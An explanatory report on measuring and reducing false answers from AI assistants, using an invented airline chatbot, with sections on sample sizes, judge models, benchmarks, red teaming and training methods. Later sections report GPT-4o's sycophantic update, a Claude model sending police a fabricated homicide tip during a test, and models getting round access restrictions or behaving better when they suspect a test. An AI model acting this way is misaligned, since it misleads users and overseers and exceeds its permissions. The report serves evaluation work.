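| Claims that are not in the ground truth | High faithfulness, low retrieval precision | The model repeats irrelevant documents |
| Missing claims | Low retrieval recall | The search did not find the right document |
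| Missing claims | High retrieval recall | The model had the document and left something out |

IMDA advises working on retrieval recall first, because models are generally good at ignoring irrelevant passages but can't use a passage they never received.

Resaro's article describes the method but doesn't publish the scores. It mentions a recall of 0.95, but only to illustrate how to read the metric. Other companies can copy the procedure, but they can't learn how often the assistant was wrong or how much the misspellings worsened its answers. Resaro also suggests that future tests give more weight to important claims and ask each question more than once. Both improvements are directly relevant to the invented airline.

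### How many questions are enough

A test on a sample of questions estimates the true failure rate, and the estimate can be too low by chance. Statisticians account for this with a 95% upper bound, which is the highest true rate that would still produce a result this good 5% of the time. As calculated earlier, the bound is about 1% for no failures in 300 questions. For three failures it is about 2.6%. The airline might declare a pass after three failures because the observed rate is exactly 1%, the pass mark, although the true rate could well be more than twice that.

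To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the airline needs more questions for every failure it finds:

| Failures found | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 |
| 1 | about 475 |
| 2 | about 630 |
| 3 | about 775 |

The airline has to choose the number of questions in advance. If it keeps adding questions until the result looks good, it gives itself several chances to pass by luck, and the 95% no longer holds.

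Small tests can also reject good products. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half of what the airline allows, has only a 22% chance of answering 300 questions without a failure. With 3,000 questions, the airline could allow up to 20 failures and still be confident that the rate was below 1%, and the same assistant would have about a 90% chance of passing.

The hypothetical airline therefore asks the assistant 3,000 questions. It finds a material false claim in 120 answers, or 4%, with a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points. The assistant clearly fails. A much smaller test would have shown this, because it takes less evidence to show that an assistant fails than to show that it passes.

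The hard gate on entry requirements needs its own test set. If one passenger question in a hundred is about visas or passports, a realistic sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of them, and 30 correct answers would still leave an upper bound of almost 10% on the error rate. IMDA suggests 30 to 50 questions for a narrow topic. That many can reveal errors but can't show that they are rare, because even 50 correct answers leave an upper bound of about 6%.

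All these figures are valid only if the questions are independent. If the airline made its 300 questions by rewording 30 originals ten times each, and the assistant tended to get all ten versions right or all ten wrong, the test would provide little more information than 30 questions.

### Asking the same question again

Answers vary from run to run, so testing a question once can miss an error. If the invented assistant gets one visa question wrong one time in ten, a single run has a 10% chance of revealing the error. Ten runs have a 65% chance, and it takes 22 runs to reach 90%.

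Repeating a test matters much less for an overall average, because lucky and unlucky answers cancel out over thousands of questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) ran its 6,000-question benchmark ten times on a sample of models and found that the overall scores barely changed, so it uses a single run. That is sound for ranking models but would be a poor choice for a hard gate, where a single bad answer matters regardless of the average.

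With a fixed budget, the airline should therefore spend most of its effort on asking different questions, and repeat questions only on topics where one failure blocks release.

### When the judge is wrong

The calculations so far have assumed that the scoring is correct. A judge model, however, passes some false answers and flags some sound ones. Its *sensitivity* is the share of false answers that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of sound answers that it passes.

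Suppose the airline's judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. Of 10,000 answers, 400 are false, and the judge flags 320 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,600 sound answers, or 480. The judge therefore flags 800 answers, 60% of which are sound, and the measured rate of false answers is 8% when the true rate is 4%.

This judge would flag 5% of the answers even if all of them were sound, so an airline that compared the judge's raw flag rate with a pass mark of 1% could never release a system.

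Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that medical statisticians have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the airline, this gives (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.75 = 4%. (Lee and colleagues count correct answers instead of false ones, which swaps the two terms but leaves the method unchanged.) To use the formula, the airline has to measure its judge's accuracy by having people label a sample of the same answers.

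The corrected figure is very sensitive to that sample. If the judge's specificity were 94% instead of 95%, a reported 8% would correspond to a true rate of 2.7%, and if it were 96%, the true rate would be 5.3%. If people label 500 randomly chosen answers from the airline and the judge scores 3,000, Lee and colleagues' uncertainty formula gives a range of roughly 1% to 7% for the true rate.

The airline could get a better estimate by using the same 500 hand labels directly, without the judge. They give 4%, with a range of about 2.3% to 5.7%. Lee and colleagues explain that a corrected judge has the greatest advantage over human labels alone when about half of the answers are wrong, and loses it as errors become rare. By their formula, a judge that is equally accurate on sound and false answers must be about 97% accurate to beat human labels at a true error rate of 4%, and about 99% accurate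 at a rate of 1%. They estimated the accuracy of seven judge models on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. On an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, was accurate enough.

#### How accurate judges are

Foo and colleagues checked GPT-4.1 as a judge against human labels on 206 answers about Singapore's policies. It flagged 89.8% of the unacceptable answers but also 24.5% of the acceptable ones. With those error rates, the invented airline's true rate of 4% would appear as 27%. The comparison is rough because only 49 of the 206 answers were acceptable and the strict standard counted serious omissions as failures. When the same model only judged whether an answer was a refusal, it made four errors in 338.

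A judge that had web search but no answer key was nearly always right when it labeled an answer false, but it labeled 59% of the mostly incorrect answers as factual. If such a judge finds few false answers, that is weak evidence that an assistant is accurate.

A judge's accuracy also depends on the subject and on which model's answers it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured accuracy with Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge that flags at random scores 0. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored between 0.64 and 0.67 when it graded two smaller models on mathematics questions. On biology, it scored 0.53 when grading one of the models and 0.18 when grading the other. A second judge, Mistral Large, scored 0.09 on the biology answers of the model for which Gemma scored 0.18, a result Fiedler could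 not distinguish from chance.

The correction formula also divides by this index. Dividing by 0.18 makes any error in the numerator more than five times as large, so the correction is least reliable when the index is low, which is when the airline would need it most.

Fiedler's results also weaken Lee and colleagues' assumption that a judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. If that were true, a team could measure its judge's errors once and use the result for every model it tests. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, sharing one measurement between models made the better model look worse, with apparent statistical confidence. The invented airline would run this risk if it measured its judge's errors on the old assistant's answers and used the result to decide whether a new model was better. Fiedler recommends reporting the index for each model separately, with its uncertainty.

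A judge can still save the airline a lot of reading. In the test of 3,000 questions, it would flag about 240 answers, and staff who read those would find 96 of the 120 false ones. They would then read a random sample of the unflagged answers to estimate how many false ones the judge had missed. People would decide what counts as false, which fits IMDA's advice that automated scoring should supplement expert judgment, not replace it.

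### What public tests measure

An airline choosing a model can consult published scores for factual accuracy before it has an assistant to test. A prominent example is AA-Omniscience, a benchmark by Jackson and colleagues at the testing company Artificial Analysis. Its original 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Each has a short, exact answer that normally only an expert would know. The models get no documents or search tools and are told that it is better to decline than to answer wrongly.

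A judge model sorts the replies into correct, partly correct, incorrect and not attempted. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. Ordinary accuracy scores reward a guess that is as likely to be wrong as right, but here such a guess gains nothing on average.

The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined. This measures how often a model answers wrongly when it could have declined, but is easy to misread as the share of answers that are false.

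At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, the score a model would get by declining every question. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. GPT-5 answered more questions correctly than Claude 4.1 Opus, 39% against 36%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, which means it answered about half of all the questions incorrectly.

Models have improved greatly since then. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a score of 67 and answers 79% of the questions correctly. The real improvement is probably larger than the difference in scores, because the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

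Claude Fable 5.2 still answers about 12% of the questions incorrectly, which is the difference between 79 and 67. It fails to get about 21% fully right, so its hallucination rate, the share of those questions that it answers incorrectly, must be somewhat over half. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%. A model can achieve a low rate by declining to answer most of what it doesn't know, even if it doesn't know much. An airline that supplies the facts itself might reasonably prefer a cautious model to a knowledgeable one, and Jackson and colleagues suggest that cautious models may suit applications that look things up.

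### Why the scores do not carry over

None of these figures predicts the invented assistant's error rate. AA-Omniscience tests what a model can recall without help, whereas the assistant answers from documents. The benchmark also selects difficult questions, while many passengers ask simple ones. The 12% could be far too high for the airline, or too low if the assistant's search often fetches the wrong page.

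Some published scores are unreliable even as measures of what the benchmark is meant to test. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 283 benchmarks and warns that test questions leak into training data and inflate the results. It adds that fixed tests poorly predict performance on new tasks and in new fields. Leakage does not seem to be a serious problem for AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions private, and across 86 models the average scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points.

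A clean benchmark still measures accuracy only on its own questions. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) summarizes guidance that NIST published in February 2026. The guidance distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which requires a different calculation. A developer can report accuracy on the fixed set exactly, but a buyer needs to know accuracy on the wider population of questions that its own users would ask.

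*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses the software engineering term "operational profile" for the mix of requests that users actually make. A program can be reliable for one group of users and unreliable for another because the groups make different requests.

The measured rate of false answers depends on the mix of questions in the test set. Suppose 500 of the invented airline's 10,000 daily questions are about refunds. The 40 false refund answers a day are then 8% of the answers about refunds, and the other 360 false answers are 3.8% of the remaining 9,500. A test with equal numbers of refund questions and other questions would give a rate of 5.9%, although only 4% of the answers passengers receive are false. During a strike, when half of all questions might be about refunds,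 the true rate would rise to 5.9% even if the assistant had not changed.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also prefer to express reliability as the chance of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. At the airline's pass mark of 1%, a travel agent who asked the assistant 100 questions would have a 37% chance of receiving no material false claim. At the present rate of 4%, the chance is below 2%. Like their method, this calculation assumes that every question starts a new session. It doesn't hold for a long conversation, in which an early mistake can affect later answers, and a test made of single questions will not detect that effect.

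Before release, the airline's call center records are a better guide to the right mix of test questions than any public benchmark, because they show what passengers ask the staff. Passengers may well type questions that they wouldn't wait on hold to ask, so the airline will have to adjust the mix once it can sample what they ask the assistant.

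## Looking for outcomes that nobody listed

The invented airline's 3,000 test questions measure how often its assistant makes the mistakes that staff thought to test for, but they can miss other failures. Some failures may occur only with inputs that nobody wrote, such as six increasingly angry messages from the same passenger instead of one calm question. The test can also trigger a failure that the scoring doesn't cover. If the assistant explains a refund correctly and then adds that the passenger has every right to shout at the gate staff, a judge model that checks for material false claims won't flag the answer.

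Doubling the test to 6,000 questions would give a more precise error rate for the known failures, but it would do little about either problem if the same people wrote the new questions and the same rule scored them. The airline needs test inputs from people who think differently from its project team, and it needs someone who is free to report things that no scoring rule covers.

### Borrowing other organizations' failures

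Reading about past incidents is an easy way for a team to find risks it hasn't listed, because an outcome that would surprise one team has often already happened to another. *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots* (Stanley and Lettie, 2024) presents a list of risks compiled this way for MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization. Stanley and Lettie searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about AI failures, for "chatbot" and "LLM" and found 135 incidents. They kept the 52 in which a conversational system's written output had led to harm or could lead to it.

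They sorted the risks into ten categories. False information is an obvious one, but the airline's team might not have thought of "performative utterances", in which a chatbot makes a deal or commitment that its owner never intended. Other categories cover chatbots that pose as people or encourage emotional dependence. In one incident, Meta's chatbot joined a discussion in a parents' support group and described a child it had made up. A test of the chatbot's knowledge of schools would probably not have revealed this behavior.

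Stanley and Lettie also list interventions at six points in a conversation. At the airline, they might work like this:

1. Software checks the passenger's question and asks for clarification if it is ambiguous.
2. Questions with high stakes, such as those about visas, go to answers that staff approved in advance, so the model does not write them.
3. Developers clean the documents and adjust the model's settings and instructions, so that the answers it does write are better.
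4. A filter or a second model checks the draft.
5. An employee reviews the draft, where there is time.
6. The interface explains the assistant's limits and helps passengers ask clearer questions.

Stanley and Lettie compare the interventions to slices of Swiss cheese. Each has holes, and a failure gets through only where the holes line up. Adding slices therefore helps only if their holes are in different places. For example, every check that relies on the airline's outdated baggage page would miss the error.

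The list also leaves out failures that no journalist heard of, such as a passenger who pays the wrong fee without noticing, because it comes from news reports. It lacks anything newer than June 2024, when Stanley and Lettie searched the database. Knowing about an earlier failure may not prevent the next one. A New York City official cited Air Canada's chatbot, which had misinformed a passenger about a refund, as an example of what a government service could not accept. Yet the city's own chatbot gave answers that conflicted with city policy on basic topics. The city added a disclaimer and described the release as a period of testing.

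### Red teams, field tests and staged release

In *red teaming*, testers deliberately try to make a system fail. At the airline, a tester might insist for 20 messages that an employee has already promised a refund, to see whether the assistant eventually accepts the claim. This can uncover failures that only occur with users who are persistent or malicious. It gives little idea of how common those failures are, because few passengers behave that way.

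In a *field test*, ordinary people use the system for realistic tasks, bringing their own purposes and misunderstandings. Testers can find out what people do with an answer as well as whether it is correct. For example, a participant might read "free of charge within 24 hours" and immediately cancel a flight, a reaction that testers could not discover by checking the answer against an answer key.

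A staged release gives the system to a small share of real users first. Its main advantage is the large number of conversations it produces. Suppose some odd behavior occurs in one conversation in 2,000. A field test with 500 conversations has only a 22% chance of including it. If the airline opened its assistant to 5% of passengers, it would get about 500 questions a day, and within two weeks the chance would be 97% (treating each question as a separate conversation). Someone would still have to notice the behavior, and if staff read 100 of those conversations a day, their chance of coming across it in two weeks would be about 50%.

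Some outcomes also depend on scale. On the stormy night described earlier, an assistant available to only 5% of passengers might have sent 20 people to the transfer desk instead of several hundred, and nobody would have noticed a problem.

### NIST's pilot with ordinary users

NIST has tried combining prepared questions with red teaming and field tests. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organizations submitted seven applications. The three scenarios were discussing a TV series without giving away the plot, planning a meal and planning a trip.

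In its evaluation plan, NIST argued that people use language models in so many ways that tests based on ground truth are irrelevant for measuring accuracy and cannot assess harm. NIST therefore designed the pilot to study people and models as one system. The argument about harm is convincing, but the one about accuracy goes too far for an application with a narrow job. For example, a test with an answer key can establish whether the airline's assistant correctly gives the cabin bag limit as 8 kilograms.

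The scenarios are deliberately harmless stand-ins for more serious risks. NIST (2025) told its testers that TV spoilers represent information an application should not reveal, such as private or dangerous material, that the meal task represents risks of personalization, including harmful bias, and that the travel task represents confident false statements.

NIST tested at three levels. In model testing, it gave the applications a short set of prepared prompts, including a question about how a trip to Baltimore would change for a friend in a wheelchair and a request for hamburgers, "the more raw, the better". Red teamers then tried to make each application break its rules, for example by getting it to suggest driving from San Diego to Honolulu. Field testers planned a meal or trip of their own, or asked about a series, and stopped when they felt they had what they needed. An application broke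 the rules if it withheld permitted information or released prohibited information, so it could not do well simply by declining to answer.

Afterwards, red teamers reported in a questionnaire whether they had produced harmful outcomes outside the original scenario, and what those were. This was the pilot's most direct search for unlisted outcomes. NIST's example scores leave this question out, perhaps because descriptions of unexpected outcomes are hard to score. A team that copies the method should read these answers individually.

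#### What the annotators could not settle

Seven annotators assessed 508 dialogues between testers and applications. Four of them answered the questions about risk, recording 964 assessments. In 741 of these, they had to decide whether the application had broken its rules. They answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell in the other 111 cases (15%).

NIST also reports results after what it calls calibration, which in annotation work means bringing annotators to a common understanding of a question. After this step there were 49 yeses, 218 noes and no undecided cases, so 18% were yeses, compared with 25% before. The figures are totals, so it is impossible to tell from them how often two annotators disagreed about the same dialogue. The second set is also much smaller and may contain different dialogues. Still, expert readers with a written rule often could not decide whether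 an application had followed it. The airline should expect similar trouble when it asks staff to judge whether an answer was "misleading", and should have them discuss some examples before they start.

#### Where annotators and users differed

NIST combined the annotators' judgments and the testers' questionnaires into scores from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk. It published three examples, each for one application on one task:

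| Task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field test, overall | Field test, annotators | Field test, users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 3.06 | 1.67 |
| Meal | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 3.56 | 2.03 |
| TV | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 3.58 | 5.00 |

The rows are not comparable because, as NIST warns, each score belongs to a different application doing a different task. The table therefore does not show that the travel application is safer than the meal planner. The scores also have no margins of error, which NIST is still working out how to calculate.

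Comparisons within a row are more useful. Red teaming gave the highest score for the travel application, model testing for the meal planner, and the field test for the TV application. A team that used only one of these methods would have missed the worst result for two of the three applications. The meal planner's result also supports using prepared questions, because someone at NIST included a request for raw hamburgers, which few people planning their own dinner would make.

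In the field tests of the travel and meal applications, users reported less risk than annotators did, probably in part because people cannot report errors they have not noticed. For example, a tester who believes an invented landmark is real will rate the answer as accurate. But the two groups answered different questions, so the gap does not measure how many errors users missed.

For the TV application, the users gave the worse score. Their answers produced a risk score of 0 for revealing spoilers and 1.67 for inaccuracy, but 5.00 each for being unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying. This pattern would fit an application that kept the plot secret by telling people very little. An assessor who counted only spoilers would have called it a success, and could not have worked out what to fix from the average of 4.29 alone.

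In September 2026, NIST followed the pilot with the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which outlines the components of an evaluation of this kind.

### The GPT-4o update that felt slightly off

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, its chat assistant, which 500 million people were using each week. The update had a serious problem, even though OpenAI had tested it in several ways and tried it on real users before the release. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that its responses were aimed too much at pleasing users. Besides flattering them, it confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

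OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The company published two accounts. In the short one, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blames too much emphasis on short-term user feedback and promises better training, more testing by users and broader evaluations. The longer account of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is far more useful to anyone who runs assessments. It reveals that some people had doubts before the launch, which the short account does not mention.

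OpenAI had tested the update on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, programming, personality and general usefulness. Its safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to block a release. It also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, which the company informally calls "vibe checks".

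The fixed tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed it as a risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI released the update, giving the users' positive response more weight than the testers' vague unease.

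The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that trained the update, then used the same kind of rating to judge it in the test. Training that rewards agreeable answers because people like them tends to produce a model that people like, so the test was very unlikely to reveal a problem with the training. User approval is also a poor sign that an answer is true. In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI says that several changes that looked beneficial separately had together weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

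People at OpenAI had therefore foreseen the risk, but it was not on the company's list of pre-release checks. The airline could easily make the same mistake if its call center staff knew that passengers often misremember their fare type but nobody told the people writing the test.

Afterwards, OpenAI committed to treating hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release, and said it would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

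Giving expert impressions enough weight to block a launch could also stop good updates. OpenAI does not report how many earlier updates felt slightly off to someone but caused no trouble, so the size of this risk is unknown. Turning each impression into a test would reduce the risk. If OpenAI had written a few dozen conversations in which a user proposes something foolish, and compared how the old and new versions responded, it would probably have known before the launch whether the impression was right. At the airline, if a member of staff found the assistant "a bit eager", the team could write 50 conversations in which the passenger is wrong about the rules and count how often the assistant agrees.

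### A false tip sent during a test

Tests can themselves cause unanticipated outcomes. In July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip the model submitted, which includes the sentence "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". The model had seen nobody, and the page contained no description.

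Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip ended up as spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic did not discover it until September 28. The police, who learned of it in October, called the delay unacceptable.

Anthropic had prohibited the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. The list did not prohibit submitting forms in general. The model left the name and contact fields empty, so it may have complied with every rule while sending the police a false statement about a killing. A longer list would have prevented this incident, but the next random page might have offered an opportunity that the longer list did not cover. Restricting the software's capabilities is more dependable than listing prohibited actions. If the test had run on saved copies of web pages,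 the police would not have received the statement.

Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content for its task and was not trying to mislead anyone, though it says this view may change. The model's intent would have made no difference to a detective who followed up the tip. It does matter for understanding and fixing the model, because training a model to be more honest might not help if it treats a real form as an exercise. The airline will face the same danger if it lets its assistant change bookings. It would have to test on a copy of the booking system, because a test on the live one could cancel a real passenger's seat.

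The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic describes the real-world effects as minimal. It has suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring works. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company investigated itself and did not publish the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the tip was a rare event or one of many.

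Recent models often infer that they are probably being tested. If a model behaves better when it makes that inference, a good result, even on a realistic test, is weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

Anthropic found most of its cases by going back through transcripts, the stored records of what its models had done. Such a search can find outcomes that no test was designed to catch, but it too depends on what people look for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three cases of models breaking into outside systems but overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this search flagged. It found no further incidents as serious as the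 four. The police tip came to light later in September, after the company had begun looking for milder cases as well.

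## Training models to make fewer false statements

When tests show that an assistant makes too many false statements, developers can train the model further. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the first stage of training makes some guessing unavoidable, and that the usual way of grading models then rewards it. Many recent methods draw on this theory. They revised the argument for the journal *Nature* in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) and added an experiment. Three of the four researchers have worked at OpenAI.

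### Why rare facts become guesses

In the first stage, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the text of a huge collection of documents. It learns spelling and grammar well because almost every sentence provides examples of both. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday can't work it out from other people's. But it has seen many dates after the words "was born on", so it produces a plausible date.

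Kalai and colleagues relate a pretrained model's rate of false output to how well its probabilities separate valid statements from false ones. Suppose a program uses those probabilities to sort a set of statements, half of them valid and half false ones picked at random. The model's rate of false output is at least about twice the program's error rate. If a person's birthday is missing from the training documents, the program can sort statements about it no better than a coin toss. It is wrong half the time, so the model must give a false date nearly all the time, as one would expect with 365 dates to choose from.

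This holds even if every training document is true, but it assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, a calibrated forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain is right on 70% of those days. Pretraining pushes models toward calibration. Adding documents that admit ignorance doesn't solve the problem either, probably because a pretrained model imitates how often people write "I don't know", which has little to do with what the model's training data contains.

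Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts are missing with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose the documents mention birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are of people who appear only once. Then about 20% of any further mentions would be of people who aren't in the documents. A pretrained model should therefore be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. For the same reason, models are more accurate about country capitals than about one airline's baggage rule.

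Some errors have other causes. Models are notorious for inventing references, even though the titles of books and articles tend to appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

### Why grading rewards guessing

Later training should remove these guesses, but developers choose methods and models largely by their benchmark scores. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Nine of the ten prominent benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed worked this way. The tenth gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" could still score lower than an answer with factual errors.

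They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, so it ranks higher on accuracy despite making more than three times as many errors. When instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first comparison was due to declining more often, not to having less knowledge.

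### Making a wrong answer cost something

The remedy is to subtract points for errors, as some school exams do. Choose a threshold *t* between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering is worthwhile only if this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − *t* turns the condition into *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. The *pt* terms cancel, which leaves *p* > *t*, so answering is worthwhile exactly when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

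For a threshold of *t* = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it is worth giving. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so "I don't know" is better. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, and the 2026 version has 3.) The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9.

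The threshold applies to each answer and does not set the overall rate of false answers. With a threshold of 0.75, an assistant may give an answer that has a 24% chance of being wrong. The invented airline could still meet its limit of 1% false answers if most answers were nearly certain, but it could exceed that limit if many were close to the threshold. For visas, where one false answer in the tests blocks release, the airline would want a much higher threshold. At 0.99, the penalty for a wrong answer is 99 points.

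Scorers have long used penalties like these. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, so that a model can adapt to it. They tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using a simple precaution against hallucination. Each model answered a question twice and gave an answer only if it judged the two consistent. Under ordinary grading, the precaution reduced errors but also reduced accuracy for all four models, in Grok 4's case from 49% to 36%. A developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the precaution improved every model's score at every penalty tried. (With no penalty, the models used the second answer to choose the better of the two instead of abstaining.)

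Without the precaution, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the instructions stated the penalty. They would have scored higher by declining every question.

### Objections to the account

The experiment changed the instructions and the scoring, but not the training. It shows that accuracy scores discourage a useful precaution, but not how much less models would hallucinate if the leaderboards changed. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people rarely tell a model how sure it should be, so a test that states the penalty is less realistic than one that doesn't.

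Researchers also disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. Cossio summarizes a proof that any computable language model must hallucinate on some inputs. The proof constructs a set of correct answers that differs from whatever the model produces. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the theory, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. These claims can both be right because they treat abstention differently. In the proof, each question has a single correct answer, so "I don't know" normally counts as a failure. Kalai and colleagues count it as valid, and they describe a program that never hallucinates because it answers only a fixed list of questions and arithmetic problems and declines everything else. That program would be of little use as a travel assistant, and developers still have to measure how many correct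 answers a model loses by being cautious.

*Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, does not consider whether statements are true. It counts any statement that the source of the documents could produce as a fact, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only when it states something that Wikipedia doesn't. The newer papers separate valid statements from errors but assume that the documents contain no errors. Real documents do contain errors, and a model that repeats those errors will make more false statements than the theory's minimum.

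Chakrabarti (2026) argues in *Reliability Scales Inversely* that missing knowledge can't explain every false statement. Models sometimes fabricate details about subjects they otherwise describe correctly, and one fabrication makes another more likely later in the same answer. Chakrabarti measured this effect in 11 open models, including six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. On one set of long answers, the smallest Qwen3 model's rate of unsupported claims started at 63% and rose by about 14% in relative terms by the end of an answer. The largest model's rate started at 11% but rose by 153% in relative terms.

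These figures don't support the paper's title, which suggests that larger models are less reliable. They imply a final error rate of about 28% for the largest model and 72% for the smallest, and the largest was still more accurate at the end of an answer than the smallest was at the beginning. Size helps, but the benefit shrinks as an answer gets longer, which a test of one-line questions won't detect. Size is also a poor guide to how cautious a model is. LFM3-1.7B, one of the smallest models mentioned earlier, has one of the lowest hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience.

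### Seven ways to treat the same model

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared several training methods on the same models, which makes each method's drawbacks easier to see. They trained each model on questions from one benchmark, CRAG, and tested it on that and three others. The table shows average results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, when it answered without documents. Current models do far better, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the percentages.

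| Further training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| General preference training (RLHF) | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
| Preference training on knowledge (RLKF) | 24.9% | 34.7% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" labels (R-Tuning) | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, right or wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
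| Reinforcement learning, three outcomes (TruthRL) | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

#### Fine-tuning on correct answers

The developer supplies questions with correct answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers. In this test, the training made the model worse. It stopped declining to answer altogether, and three quarters of its answers were wrong. Wei and colleagues think this happened because many training answers were outside the model's knowledge, so the model learned to give specific answers without a basis.

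According to Kalai and colleagues, Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning on new information at first reduced hallucination and later increased it. In 2025 Kang and colleagues found that fine-tuning can reinforce hallucination, particularly where a model is uncertain. So if the hypothetical airline had a supplier fine-tune a model on its fare rules, the model might learn some of the rules but also become more likely to make up others.

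#### Preference training

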